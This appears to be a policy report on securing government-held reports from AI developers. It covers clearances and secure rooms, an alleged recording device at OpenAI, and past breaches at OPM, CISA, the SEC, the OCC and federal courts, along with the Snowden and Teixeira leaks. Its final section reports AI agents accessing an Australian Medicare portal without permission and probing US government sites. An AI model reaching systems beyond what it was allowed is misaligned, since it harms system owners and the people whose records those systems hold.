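If the branch handles SCI only occasionally, it could seek a co-use agreement with a federal agency in the area, such as the FBI's San Francisco office or Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. The laboratory might worry developers less than the FBI would, but it is about 45 miles away. Under ODNI's standards, a SCIF can store another organisation's SCI for up to seven days without a co-use agreement, and its security officer can occasionally lend a conference room for a discussion. These exceptions would cover an analyst who flew in from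 Washington for a week to investigate an incident.

If the branch later needed SCI every day, it could ask for a permanent secure working area. Staff can read and discuss SCI there, but they must destroy the papers or return them to a SCIF or vault before leaving the room unattended. This would be less convenient than a full SCIF, but the San Francisco office would hold no SCI at night for a burglar to steal.

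## Clearing company staff, state officials and outside auditors

The analyst can now read the warning about Larkfield in a borrowed SCIF, but nobody at Larkfield can. Secrecy can also keep mistakes from being corrected. If she misunderstands how Larkfield counts its experiments and repeats the error in her Secret comparison of developers, she can't show the passage to the Larkfield engineers who could correct it in five minutes.

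The problem is worse if the government acts on the analysis. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend work on a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The developer could demand a quick hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, according to the summary from Rep. Trahan's office. If the evidence were classified, Larkfield would need a lawyer who already had a clearance, because a provisional order would last 45 days and a Top Secret clearance takes about five months on average.

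### How a company gets a facility clearance

To discuss classified findings, Larkfield normally needs a facility clearance, which is a determination that a company may hold or access classified information. Larkfield can't apply for one itself, according to *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information* in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR). A government agency or a cleared company must sponsor it in connection with a contract or agreement. Commerce should probably sign a short agreement with Larkfield about discussing classified findings, because a legal duty to send reports may not be enough for sponsorship.

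DCSA handles facility clearances for the Defense Department and many other agencies, including Commerce. It checks that a company is organised under American law, operates in the United States and has a record of lawful conduct. Three officials must get and keep clearances: the senior manager, a facility security officer and an official responsible for insider threats. One employee can hold more than one of these posts. According to the eCFR, each official's clearance must match the level of the company's clearance. DCSA may also require clearances for other executives and directors, or let the board formally exclude them from classified information.

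Other employees can then get clearances, but under the rules in eCFR, companies must keep their requests to a minimum and can't build up "a cache of cleared employees". Larkfield therefore couldn't clear 50 engineers in case something went wrong, but it could clear the few who would regularly discuss the government's findings.

A facility clearance alone doesn't allow Larkfield to store classified papers. DCSA approves storage separately, and if the storage area has an alarm, federal regulations (eCFR) require people with Secret clearances to monitor the alarm. Larkfield could avoid this expense by sending its staff to read the papers at Commerce's office.

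### Foreign investors and researchers

DCSA asks each company about its foreign owners, lenders, customers and other ties. It then judges whether a foreign interest could use its influence to obtain classified information or disrupt classified work. It considers the investor's country, that country's record of spying and the size of the stake. A company under such influence can't get a clearance until it agrees to a remedy.

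| Foreign investor's position | Possible remedy | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Owns shares but can't choose a director | Board resolution | The board certifies every year that the investor has no access to classified information |
| Can have a director but doesn't control the company | Security control agreement | At least one cleared American outsider joins the board, with no limits on the company's access |
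| Controls the company | Special security agreement | The investor keeps a minority voice on the board, and access to Top Secret and some other material usually needs a separate national-interest finding |
| Controls the company but gives up its votes | Voting trust or proxy agreement | Cleared Americans vote the shares, with no limits on the company's access |

OpenAI's investors include MGX, an Abu Dhabi fund, and Anthropic's include Qatar's sovereign wealth fund. If a foreign investor has only a minority stake and no board seat, the company might need only a board resolution to address the foreign ownership when it seeks a facility clearance.

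Ordinary business ties may take longer to review. At the March 2026 meeting of the industrial security advisory committee, an industry member asked DCSA to narrow its question about agreements with foreign persons, saying companies needed months of internal work to answer it (NISPPAC). A developer with customers around the world could have thousands of such agreements. DCSA can ask a company to change a loan or contract, rely less on foreign income, or separate its classified work from the rest of the business.

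Non-citizens at a company face much the same limits on access to classified information as those in government. An exception for people with special expertise applies only if no suitable citizen is readily available, and it doesn't cover Top Secret or intelligence information. A British researcher who designed Larkfield's monitoring tool might be able to read a Secret passage about the tool, but not the intelligence agency's warning that someone is trying to defeat it.

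A foreign chief executive would be a bigger obstacle, because the company's senior manager normally has to hold a clearance. Some companies set up a subsidiary that works only for the US government, according to *Facility security clearance basics*, a law firm primer from Cooley GO. Larkfield could put an American in charge of such a subsidiary. But the people who understood Larkfield's newest model might all work for the parent company, and the subsidiary's staff couldn't tell them what they had read.

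Much of Google DeepMind's research staff is in London, but a US facility clearance covers only sites in the United States. The US government could send information approved for release to Britain through the British government, which has its own system for clearing companies. This route would work better for an occasional Secret warning than for weekly questions about a report.

### Briefing a few people

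If Larkfield doesn't need regular access, Commerce could ask for a limited facility clearance covering one narrow agreement or circumstance. Commerce would have to show a compelling need and accept the risk in writing. Larkfield would still have to meet most of the usual requirements, even though its staff could see less.

The Department of Homeland Security has a simpler way to clear company staff to receive cybersecurity warnings. The eCFR describes a programme under which the department can clear private-sector partners who help protect critical infrastructure, and can itself do much of the work of a company's security officer. Larkfield's head of security would be a good candidate if Homeland Security agreed that an AI developer belonged in the programme. He would still need a clearance, so Commerce should nominate him before an incident.

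In an emergency, an agency head can disclose classified information to someone not otherwise eligible if necessary to respond to an imminent threat to life or to defend the country. Obama's classification order requires the agency to limit how much it discloses and to how many people. A foreign intelligence service's preparations to steal a dangerous model's weights might justify such a disclosure, but a disagreement over Larkfield's automation figures wouldn't.

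In each case, the person who hears the briefing can't repeat it to colleagues who lack clearances, so Larkfield's head of security would still need an unclassified repair instruction to give his engineers.

### Developers' existing classified work

Some developers already have staff with clearances. In January 2025, OpenAI announced that it would put a model on a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory for work that included nuclear security, and that cleared OpenAI researchers would advise on its use. That June, Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a group of models for agencies that work in classified environments.

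In 2026 the Defense Department agreed with several companies, including OpenAI, Google and xAI, to use their models on classified networks. OpenAI said in February that its agreement would involve cleared engineers and safety researchers. The department and Anthropic fell out early that year over limits on military use of Claude, so Commerce shouldn't assume that the department will always sponsor clearances for every major developer.

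These announcements don't show how many of a developer's staff could discuss a classified analysis, or at what level. Companies can't advertise their facility clearances, though they can advertise jobs that require a personal clearance. Commerce should ask DCSA what clearances each developer already has, because agencies generally accept one another's facility clearances. Employees who maintain a model for the military would still need a separate reason to read Commerce's findings about their company.

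### The recording device at OpenAI

Government meetings about unclassified reports will often take place in a developer's ordinary conference rooms. In the OpenAI case, federal prosecutors charged Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer, in October 2026 with trying to record conversations in such a room. He has pleaded not guilty.

The criminal complaint alleges that the employee hid the device in toilet paper behind a television, according to AP's *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room*. OpenAI found it on 30 September, about two days after prosecutors say he installed it. The room had no camera at the time. OpenAI then added one, which allegedly recorded him checking behind the television. Engadget's *OpenAI says it found a 'sophisticated recording device' hidden in its offices* (2026) reports that he was not authorised to enter the room.

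Asianet Newsable reported that the complaint mentions "government engagements" discussed in the room, which could mean anything from a safety briefing to a sales meeting. The published accounts do not allege that the device captured classified information or a report to government. OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed model weights, source code or customer data.

A magistrate judge refused Alfozan bail on 19 October, partly because of his ties to Saudi Arabia, where he is a citizen. Metz and Mekelburg report in *OpenAI staffer accused of planting recording device in office denied bail* that the Saudi consulate had offered to pay his whole bond. Prosecutors later told the court they knew of no evidence that he had spied, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government.

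On 24 November the judge allowed Alfozan's release on a $1 million bond, saying "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," according to Hindustan Times' *'No spy story'*. At the same hearing, a prosecutor said that one of Alfozan's devices held 540 recordings, dozens of them allegedly of OpenAI meetings, and that his computer contained trade-secret material. An engineer could have had such material for his work. Alfozan's lawyer expects most or all of the government's concerns to prove unfounded. The trial is due to start on 20 January 2027, though the defence plans to ask for a delay.

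An accredited SCIF would have made the alleged bugging much harder. Alfozan is a permanent resident, not a citizen, so he would ordinarily have needed an escort to enter. Staff would have kept personal recorders outside, and a security officer would have controlled the television and anything plugged into it. An alarm would also have protected the room when it was empty.

But a cleared employee could still smuggle in a small device, because guards don't search everyone thoroughly. A SCIF elsewhere in the building also wouldn't protect the conference room where executives discuss product plans with uncleared colleagues. Government buildings have the same weakness. In 1999 the FBI discovered that Russian intelligence had hidden a transmitter in the woodwork of a State Department conference room.

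Commerce could ask developers to discuss unclassified reports in a locked room with a camera at the door, blocked USB ports and regular searches for devices. Commerce's own meeting rooms need the same protection.

### State officials, verifiers and Congress

Other people who could receive reports or oversee developers have different sponsors.

| Reader | Who sponsors the clearance | Where they can read classified material |
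|---|---|---|
| State officials | A federal agency, usually Homeland Security | Secret in approved state space, and Top Secret at a site a federal agency runs |
| Independent verifiers under the FRONTIER Act | Not settled, though Commerce is the best choice | Commerce's rooms, or their own approved premises |
| Members of Congress | Nobody, since they have access through their office | Secure rooms in the Capitol complex, or at an agency |
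| Congressional staff | Their committee or member, through the chamber's security office | The same rooms as members |

Executive Order 13549, which President Obama issued in 2010, normally limits state officials to Secret clearances. A federal sponsor can approve higher access for someone with a particular need. Governors can see classified information without a background investigation once they sign a nondisclosure agreement, but they can't pass that privilege to an attorney general or a financial regulator.

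Many states already have secure rooms in fusion centres, where state and federal officials share information about threats. California's Office of Emergency Services helps run one in Sacramento, so it has less to set up than New York's financial regulator.

A clearance might be of limited use to state attorneys general. Under the July bill, those who opted in to receive reports could seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. But they couldn't use an analysis classified Secret in a public lawsuit, so they would need unclassified evidence of the same violation. Commerce should tell them which facts came from the developer's unclassified report.

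The bill's verifiers would have access to a developer's unredacted records at any time, but the summary from Rep. Trahan's office doesn't mention clearances. Most of the verifiers' work wouldn't require a clearance, because the records belong to the company. A verifier would need one to learn, for example, whether a foreign intelligence service was exploiting a weakness the verifier had found.

A developer with a facility clearance could sponsor its verifier, but the verifier would then depend on the developer for access as well as fees. The Commerce Department would be a better sponsor, and could require each licensed verifier to keep a small cleared team. The bill lets verifiers subcontract specialised work, and any subcontractor that needed classified information would need its own facility clearance. A testing company based in London would need an American subsidiary, which would go through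 the foreign-ownership review.

Members of Congress don't undergo background investigations to access classified information, though House members must sign an oath of secrecy. Members rely on their staff to read long technical documents, but staff need clearances, and each chamber limits how many people in an office can have them.

Under the July bill, Congress would receive every emergency order and a report every six months on how the Secretary had used the power. The bill's annual review of the verifier market would go to the House and Senate commerce committees, which handle classified material less often than the intelligence committees. If Commerce put the intelligence behind an order in a separate annex, uncleared committee staff could still examine the technical case against the model.

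## The 2015 breach of the Office of Personnel Management

Everyone cleared to read developers' reports, from the Commerce analyst to Larkfield's head of security, must first give the government a detailed record of their private life. In 2014 and 2015 intruders stole millions of these records from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the federal government's human resources agency, which then ran most background investigations. *The OPM Data Breach* (2016), a report by the House Oversight Committee's Republican staff, is the fullest public account of the theft, though the committee's Democrats dispute parts of it.

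### Two intruders, one expulsion

Investigators never fully established how or when the intruders first got in. The House Oversight Committee's *Timeline of Key Events* (2016) dates the first known access to July 2012, based on malware that investigators found three years later. The first signs of the activity that led to the big thefts are from December 2013, but OPM didn't notice them until 2015.

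On 20 March 2014, US-CERT, the Homeland Security team that helps agencies deal with cyberattacks, told OPM that data was leaving its network. The two organisations decided to watch the intruder to learn what they were after. Meanwhile, the intruder copied documents about the systems that held background investigations. A witness told the committee that some of these documents might have contained account names, machine names and network addresses, which would help anyone planning to steal the investigation files.

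On 7 May a second intruder logged in with credentials that OPM had issued to KeyPoint, a background investigation contractor, and installed malware and a backdoor, a hidden way to get back in. OPM was still watching the first intruder, who soon installed software to record keystrokes on several database administrators' workstations. According to Krebs on Security (2016), which quotes the committee's report at length, the keystroke recording prompted OPM to act. On 27 May OPM expelled the first intruder in an operation it called the "Big Bang", without knowing that the second was there.

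The second intruder reached the mainframe that held the investigation files by 23 June 2014, according to Dark Reading. *The OPM breach details you haven't seen* (FCW, 2015) uses an official chronology to show that the files left the network from 3 July into August. In October the intruders moved into an Interior Department data centre that held OPM's personnel records, which they copied on 15 December. They appear to have taken fingerprint data around 26 March 2015.

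In July 2014, after press reports of the first intrusion, OPM acknowledged that someone had stolen material but said that no personal information had been lost. It did not disclose that the stolen documents described the investigation systems. The second intruder was copying the investigation files that same month.

On 15 April 2015, a contractor on OPM's security team reported suspicious traffic to the web address opmsecurity.org, which was registered to Steve Rogers, Captain America's real name. By then, the second intruder had been in OPM's network for more than eleven months. OPM announced the loss of the personnel records on 4 June and of the investigation files on 9 July, twelve weeks after the discovery.

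Press reports credited the discovery to CyTech, a company that demonstrated its product at OPM on 21 April. The committee's senior Democrat, Elijah Cummings, disputed this in a letter published by the House Oversight Committee Democrats. He wrote that OPM had found the same malware five or six days earlier. The Republican timeline also says that OPM's own contractor raised the alarm before CyTech did, so the evidence favours Cummings on this point.

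### What they took and who wanted it

The intruders stole background-investigation records on about 21.5 million people, personnel files on 4.2 million and the fingerprints of 5.6 million. Many people are in more than one group, so the total number affected is about 22.1 million. The investigation records covered about 19.7 million applicants and 1.8 million others, mostly their spouses and partners. At a June 2015 hearing, OPM's chief information officer, Donna Seymour, said the records went back to 1985, according to PBS.

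A clearance questionnaire is useful to a foreign intelligence service because it puts a person's weak points in one document. An intelligence officer could use it to choose whom to approach and whether to use money, flattery or threats. The foreign contacts listed in it are also at risk, since their own governments can question them about the American who listed them. In ODNI's case study of the breach, Joel Brenner, a former senior counsel at the NSA, calls the files "crown jewel material".

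The stolen files could also expose people who weren't in them. The CIA did its own background checks, so anyone listed as an American diplomat but missing from the OPM files might be a CIA officer. Krebs on Security cites a Washington Post report that the CIA withdrew officers from the US embassy in Beijing for this reason.

Most American officials and outside analysts blame China. According to Federal News Network, the Republican report linked the first intruder to a hacking group called Axiom and the second to one called Deep Panda, based on malware and methods like those in earlier attacks. Security companies associate both groups with China, but CyberScoop noted that the report did not directly blame the Chinese government. In 2015 James Clapper, then Director of National Intelligence, called China the leading suspect, and in 2020 Attorney General William Barr attributed the theft to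 China. China denied that its government was responsible and said it had arrested criminal hackers. The attribution is probably right, but no court has tested it because American prosecutors haven't publicly charged anyone with the theft itself.

### Which controls were missing

OPM had plenty of warning. Its Office of the Inspector General published the *Federal Information Security Management Act Audit* (2014) five months before the agency found the second intruder. The audit and the committee's account of the intrusion together show six weaknesses.

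| Weakness | What auditors or investigators found | Missing control |
|---|---|---|
| Login | None of OPM's 47 major applications required a government smart card | A second proof of identity for every user, including contractors |
| Inventory | OPM had no accurate central list of its servers and databases | A complete record of what it had to protect |
| Authorization | 11 of the 47 systems lacked a valid authorization to operate | A current security assessment before a system may run |
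| Separation | An intruder with a contractor's login reached the mainframe, then another department's data centre | Barriers between parts of the network |
| Logging | The central monitoring tool received data from only about 80% of major systems | Complete logs, with few enough false alarms for staff to check |
| Follow-up | 38 of the 47 systems had repairs more than 120 days overdue | Deadlines with consequences for missing them |

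The committee concluded that two-factor login, which requires a card or token as well as a password, would have stopped the intruder's continued access. OPM introduced it for remote users in early 2015, years after the government's deadline. However, the 2014 audit found that over 95% of OPM's workstations and its remote-access software already required a card to reach the network. Nextgov's *Congressional Probe Says OPM Hackers Arrived in 2012* (2016) reports that 99% of users needed only a password. These figures may measure different things, because a workstation can require a card while the same person's account accepts a password elsewhere.

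Two-factor login also may not stop an intruder who already has a backdoor. According to IAPP, Andy Ozment, a Homeland Security official, testified that two-factor login had blocked further unauthorised access from January 2015. But in the committee's timeline, the intruders took fingerprint data in March. Both accounts can be right if Ozment meant only that stolen passwords no longer worked, and the intruders used malware they had already installed.

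An authorization to operate is a senior official's signed decision that a computer system's security risk is acceptable. Of the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) systems that lacked one, two belonged to the office that ran background investigations, and another two supported over 65% of the systems that OPM operated itself. Michael Esser, who was in charge of the audits, told the House committee that his office had recommended that OPM's director consider shutting down systems without authorization (*OPM*, 2015). OPM shut down none of them. Esser acknowledged that his own office co-owned one of these systems.

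OPM agreed that it should keep authorizations current but denied that the lapses amounted to a "material weakness", the auditors' most serious category. According to a later audit quoted in FedScoop's *Audit*, a system without authorization isn't necessarily insecure, but it is much more likely to have undiscovered flaws. The lapses meant that OPM hadn't fully reassessed systems that held some of its most sensitive files, though they didn't let the intruders in.

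**Logging.** Some systems sent no data to the monitoring tool, while others sent so much that analysts had a backlog of false alarms. Poor logging also limited the later investigation. The committee's report says the country will never know with complete certainty which documents the intruders took.

Since 2008, the auditors had recommended annual security tests of every system. They had also been criticising OPM's management of computer security since 2007, when separate offices ran their own systems, often under people with no security training. By 2014 OPM was moving that work to a central team, and the auditors rated the problem as less severe than before.

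The Democrats blamed weak security requirements for contractors. Cummings argued in the House Oversight Committee Democrats' *Cummings Releases Staff Memo on Cyber Attacks Against OPM* (2016) that nobody else in government had detected the intruders, and that OPM caught them with tools Seymour had deployed. This defence is fair to Seymour but less convincing for OPM, which gave KeyPoint's staff access to its network and decided what a stolen login could reach. OPM also spent only $7 million on cybersecurity in fiscal 2015, the least of the 24 agencies in a budget table that the Republican report reprints.

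The House Oversight Committee called the breach preventable in its summary of findings. It was more cautious in the report itself, where it said that basic controls and faster use of new tools could have delayed the theft, reduced it or potentially prevented it. Katherine Archuleta, OPM's director at the time, argued that no single system is immune to such attacks, but better separation and logging could have limited how much an intruder took before anyone noticed.

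### What the breach cost

Archuleta resigned in July 2015, and Seymour left the following February. OPM also shut down the online system for clearance questionnaires for several weeks while it fixed a security flaw.

In 2016 the government moved background investigations into a new bureau within OPM and made the Defense Department responsible for the bureau's computer systems. In 2019 it transferred the whole operation to DCSA, the Defense Department agency that would investigate the Commerce analyst.

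OPM hired a company for about $20 million to protect the 4.2 million people in the personnel files from identity theft. The inspector general found that officials had broken contracting rules in their hurry. The first award to protect the 21.5 million people in the investigation files was about $133 million, under a government-wide arrangement estimated at $500 million over five years. Other agencies could use that arrangement too, so the larger figure isn't the cost of this breach. Congress later extended the protection to ten years. Credit monitoring can detect accounts opened in a person's name but not whether a foreign intelligence service has read their file.

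Two federal employees' unions sued over the breach. One of them, the American Federation of Government Employees (AFGE), filed a class action against OPM and KeyPoint in June 2015 (AFGE 2015). A trial court dismissed the cases in 2017, but an appeals court revived AFGE's in 2019. The defendants settled in 2022 for $63 million, of which the government paid $60 million. People had to show a financial loss to claim a share, which excluded most of those whose records were stolen.

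OPM's security improved slowly after the breach. In 2017 GAO found that OPM had completed 11 of the 19 changes US-CERT recommended. GAO had made 80 recommendations of its own, and its *Information Security* (2018) reported that over a third were still open. OPM had implemented 51 by September 2018, according to Biometric Update. It refused to implement one of the other 29, which called for a security tool on contractors' workstations, even though the second intruder had logged in with a contractor's credentials. OPM said it had other safeguards, but GAO said OPM hadn't provided evidence of them.

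Ten years after the discovery, the OPM Office of the Inspector General's *Federal Information Security Modernization Act Audit* (2025) rated the agency's security programme at level 2 of 5, meaning it has written policies but doesn't apply them consistently. Of the 55 systems the auditors checked for logging, 19 didn't meet the basic standard, and OPM wasn't feeding logs into its central monitoring tool for investigations. The audit did find strong login protection on OPM's public-facing systems. The audit covers OPM's current network, not the investigation systems that DCSA took over.

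### How far the case applies to AI reports

OPM's investigation files were unclassified, as most of the reports held by a receiving body would be. A single questionnaire might help a spy recruit the person who filled it out, but the thief took millions, which together formed a directory of people trusted with American secrets. A collection of every developer's reports would likewise be more useful to a thief than any single report. Documents describing OPM's systems were also valuable, so a receiving body should protect the plans for its report storage system as carefully as the reports themselves.

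A store of AI reports would contain far fewer records than OPM did. Under the July bill's default schedule, five very large developers would together send at least 30 documents a year. An intruder who stayed as long as the second one at OPM could therefore read about 28 new reports before anyone noticed. Monitoring for unusually large transfers might miss the theft, because a year of reports could fit in a single email attachment.

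Technical reports usually lose value much faster than personal records. A fingerprint stolen in 2015 still identifies the same person, and a relative abroad can be pressured for decades. Larkfield's account of how it divides computing power might be out of date within a year, and a report of a weakness even sooner. Deleting old reports would therefore help, but an eleven-month delay in detecting a breach could cover the whole period when a report was most useful to a thief. Some reports would keep their value longer, such as a description of a training method that competitors hadn't discovered.

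Intruders could alter reports as well as steal them. Ozment testified that the OPM intruders had access that would have let them alter data, though he had no evidence that they did and said his colleagues thought it unlikely. An intruder in a report store could delete a warning about stolen model weights or understate a developer's risks, and officials might then act on a false report. The store would therefore need to let the receiving body check its copy against the developer's.

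The breach also affects the people who would staff a receiving body. An employee borrowed from the Defense Department who first got a clearance in 2010 is probably in the stolen files, perhaps with details of a sibling abroad or an old debt. If a foreign intelligence service learned who had joined the new office, it could look them up in those files. AI specialists who had never applied for a federal job or clearance before the breach are less exposed, though a few may be in the files because they were married to someone who had applied.

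## Other breaches and leaks of government-held reports

In January 2024 an intruder got into a federal system that chemical companies had used to describe weak points in their own security. Its contents were much more like AI developers' reports than the files about people stolen from OPM were.

### Chemical companies' security plans

The Chemical Security Assessment Tool belonged to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps other federal agencies defend their computers. Companies that held dangerous chemicals had to report their stocks through it. By 2023 CISA had designated about 3,200 sites as high-risk, according to GAO's *Chemical Security*. Those sites also had to file a vulnerability assessment and a security plan. According to CISA's *Chemical Security Assessment Tool (CSAT) Ivanti Notification*, these files could show where a site's security features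 were, what alarms and locks it used, and how it protected its computers.

The intruder came in through an Ivanti Connect Secure appliance, a device that lets staff reach an internal network from outside. On 19 January CISA had ordered federal agencies to protect themselves against newly discovered flaws in these devices. CISA says it quickly complied with its own order, but its letter to the companies says the intrusion took place from 23 to 26 January (CISA, 2024). The intruder installed a hidden tool for running commands and used it several times over two days.

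A security researcher and one of CISA's suppliers alerted the agency, according to a letter from its then director, Jen Easterly, which Senator Charles Grassley (2025) released. CISA then took the system offline. Easterly also wrote that CISA had assessed the system and authorised it to operate, which OPM had failed to do for some of its systems. The authorisation did not protect the system from a flaw that was probably unknown when officials signed it.

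Investigators never showed that the intruder stole anything. CISA told the companies that it had encrypted all the files and had found no sign that data had left or that the intruder had moved beyond the Ivanti device. The Department of Homeland Security gave Congress a less reassuring account, which Grassley also released. It said that because the old system recorded little and gave investigators little visibility, CISA "cannot disprove access or exfiltration with a high degree of confidence". Investigators also found copies of the encryption keys inside the system, though CISA said the system's design would have hidden them from the intruder.

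CISA wrote to the companies about the breach on 20 June, almost five months after it happened. Journalists had reported in March that someone had breached CISA, but the agency wouldn't name the systems, according to The Record's *Senate leader demands answers from CISA on Ivanti-enabled hack of sensitive systems*. If a receiving body took that long to warn Larkfield about a stolen report, Larkfield would probably send it at least one more quarterly summary before learning of the theft.

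The system also held personal details of 506,191 people whom the government had checked for terrorist ties. CISA couldn't warn them directly because it had never collected their addresses, so it asked their employers to notify them. Collecting less information leaves less to steal, but the office still needs a way to contact anyone a theft would harm.

### Why the files were still there

Congress had let the chemical programme's legal authority expire on 28 July 2023, almost six months before the intrusion. Companies no longer had to file anything, but CISA kept what they had already sent. In its Federal Register notice *Revision of a Currently Approved Information Collection for Chemical-Terrorism Vulnerability Information (CVI)* (2024), CISA said it "continues to possess and safeguard" the files under a separate law on protecting information. It was still getting requests to see them, and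 the administration wanted Congress to revive the programme.

Federal record-keeping rules also discouraged deletion. The Department of Homeland Security's *Request for Records Disposition Authority* (2007) scheduled a site's data in the tool for deletion ten years after the site became inactive. If that schedule still applied in 2023, and the lapse made every site inactive, officials would have kept the files until 2033.

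CISA could have kept the files and still protected them by moving them to storage with no outside connection as soon as the programme lapsed. GAO reported in September 2026 that when it asked to review the programme's data, CISA no longer kept it in a readily accessible format. This makes the data harder to audit, but two years earlier it would also have made the data harder for an intruder to reach.

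Some proposals for AI would create the same kind of file. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, draws options from American security rules for the chemical, nuclear and other industries. One option is a new institute in the Commerce Department to which developers of high-risk models would submit security plans and quarterly risk reports. The study rates this option highest for security because the institute could require defences against foreign states. But the institute would also hold every developer's security plan, so it would need to meet a security standard at least as high as the one it enforced.

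### Company filings at the Securities and Exchange Commission

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) runs EDGAR, the system through which companies file their financial reports. A company can first send a test filing to check that EDGAR will accept it, and some companies put their real, unpublished results in these tests. In 2016 intruders exploited a software flaw in the part of EDGAR that handled test filings.

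The Justice Department said in 2019 that the group had taken thousands of files. According to the SEC, traders traded on the stolen results before 157 earnings announcements between May and October 2016 and made at least $4.1 million. In one theft described by prosecutors, a company uploaded a test filing at 3:32 p.m. and the intruders copied it six minutes later. A trader then bought about $2.4 million of the company's shares before it announced its results at 4:02 p.m.

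SEC staff detected the intrusion in 2016 and repaired the flaw, but the commission did not learn until August 2017 that someone might have traded on the filings. Jay Clayton, who had become chairman that May, disclosed the breach in September. He now chairs the Super Intelligence Force, which is considering what AI companies should have to report.

The filings were valuable to thieves for only about half an hour, and no deletion rule works that fast. A developer's incident report could also be most valuable in its first few hours. The receiving body should tell developers to use invented data when they test its submission system, and it should reject test files that look real.

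### A bank regulator's email

An intruder had access to email at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, for much longer. The intruder read staff mailboxes in the office's Microsoft cloud system through an administrative account that ran software and did not belong to any individual employee. Microsoft noticed the unusual activity and warned the office on 11 February 2025. The next day, staff confirmed that the activity was unauthorised and disabled the account, according to the OCC's (2025) letter to bank chief executives.

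Fortune (2025), citing a draft letter to Congress, reported that the intruder had access to about 150,000 emails from May 2023 onwards, a period of about 21 months. The mailboxes included those of senior deputy comptrollers and supervisors of international banks. SecurityWeek, citing Bloomberg, reported that 103 accounts were compromised. The office had at first said publicly that a "limited number" of accounts were affected, which was true but gave little idea of how much they contained.

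The OCC (2025) said in April that the emails included highly sensitive information about the financial condition of banks. Rodney Hood, then its acting head, blamed "long-held organizational and structural deficiencies" and promised accountability for any internal findings that staff had missed. The OCC also tightened its oversight of the contractor that managed the email system. The OCC hasn't publicly named the intruder.

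Banks normally sent supervisory files through two systems, BankNet and Large File Transfer. The office asked outside specialists to check both, but the breach it described was in email. Examiners email each other about the files and attach copies, so information can leak through their mailboxes even if the system that stores the files is secure. Bloomberg reported that JPMorgan Chase and BNY cut back the information they sent the office electronically after the disclosure. AI developers might also share less after a breach, which would leave the receiving body with less detailed reports.

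The chemical and banking cases also call for different remedies. An intruder who can open everything in a store of reports could read those already there and any that arrive before someone notices the break-in.

| Intruder's stay | Reports exposed if the store keeps ten years | Reports exposed if the store keeps one year |
|---|---|---|
| Two days, as in the chemical case | 300 | 30 |
| 21 months, as at the bank regulator | About 350 | About 80 |

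Deleting old reports cuts exposure by nine-tenths in the short intrusion. It also helps a great deal in the long one, but most of the 80 reports still exposed would be new, and only faster detection could protect those.

### Sealed files in the federal courts

American courts keep sealed documents, such as applications for search warrants and agreements with informants, in the same electronic filing system as their public records. On 7 August 2025 the federal judiciary said it was strengthening protection for sensitive documents after "recent escalated cyberattacks" on the system. Politico had reported a day earlier that the attack might have exposed the identities of confidential informants in several districts. The judiciary didn't say in its statement how long the intruders had been in the system or how many files they had reached.

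Politico later reported that the intruders had used software flaws the judiciary had known about since a breach in 2020. The New York Times reported that investigators had found evidence that Russia was at least partly responsible, and that the intruders had searched for criminal cases involving people with Russian and Eastern European surnames. Both accounts rely on unnamed sources, but they fit the judiciary's description of the attacks as sophisticated and persistent.

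In January 2021, after the earlier breach, the judiciary told courts to accept "highly sensitive" documents only on paper or on a secure device, and to keep them on computers with no network connection. But it advised that many sealed filings wouldn't qualify as highly sensitive, and each court decided which ones did. After the 2025 attack, some courts took more of their sealed criminal filings off the shared system.

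A receiving body that sorts reports into tiers could make the same mistake. If the most secure tier is slow to use, staff will be tempted to reserve it for a handful of documents, and a thief who reaches the next tier down may still find most of what they want. The body should decide which tier each type of report belongs in before it starts receiving them, and check a sample of the reports in the lower tiers every few months.

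### Edward Snowden and Jack Teixeira

Two of the best-known American leaks came from people cleared for Top Secret and SCI material. Both worked on the computer systems that held the material, and their jobs did not require them to read most of what they removed.

Edward Snowden was a contractor at an NSA site in Hawaii. As a systems administrator, he maintained computers and controlled other people's access to them. The House Intelligence Committee concluded in 2016 that he had begun copying documents in bulk in the summer of 2012 and had removed about 1.5 million. Snowden has disputed the committee's account. He gave journalists far fewer documents, between 50,000 and 200,000 according to an estimate by the NSA's director at the time. The public learned of the leak when newspapers began publishing the documents in June 2013, after he had left the country.

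A company carried out a new background investigation of Snowden in 2011 but didn't verify his account of an earlier security violation, according to a later government review reported by The Wall Street Journal. The NSA also hadn't installed its latest leak-detection software at the Hawaii site, Reuters reported. Snowden's job gave him a good excuse for moving large numbers of files, so even a suspicious colleague might have taken the copying for routine work.

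Jack Teixeira, an airman in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, helped maintain an intelligence unit's network. For more than a year he shared classified material with people he knew on Discord, an online chat service, first typing out passages and later photographing printed pages. Much of it concerned the war in Ukraine. Officials discovered the leak in April 2023, after the photographs spread to other sites, and the FBI arrested him within days. He pleaded guilty and received a 15-year sentence in 2024.

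Teixeira's supervisors told him in September 2022 to stop taking notes on intelligence, and the next month to stop looking into it so deeply. In January 2023 a colleague again saw him reading material unrelated to his job. The Air Force Inspector General found that some members of the unit had deliberately withheld what they knew from security officials, and that reporting it could have shortened the leak by several months. The unit had no system for monitoring what people printed on the night shift. The Air Force disciplined 15 people.

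Continuous vetting would probably not have caught either man sooner, because it checks police and financial records, and the useful evidence was on the network and in the office. A receiving body with 20 specialists would have only a few administrators, but each might be able to copy every report it holds. The body should therefore give administrators only the access to reports that their work requires, and have a second person approve any bulk copying. It also needs someone outside the administrators' chain of command to whom staff can report concerns.

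Such checks may discourage analysts from looking for connections between developers' reports. An analyst who compares reports will open many documents that a narrow reading of her job might not cover, and she may stop if every unusual search starts an inquiry. The office can reduce that problem by recording why she has access to each group of reports, so that reviewers can tell a broad assignment from idle curiosity.

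### AI agents in government systems

AI agents also accessed a government system without permission in June 2026, when they reached a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI's agents also probed US government websites that summer, and in September the company paused training of its latest models, according to the Associated Press. Probing a site doesn't necessarily mean getting into it, so the US incidents don't by themselves amount to thefts of government records.

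An AI agent can reach a government system even if nobody wanted the files in it, because it may treat the system as one more place to look while trying to finish some other task. Access controls designed to stop human spies should still work against an agent, but an office can't assume its reports are safe just because no foreign intelligence service is interested in them.

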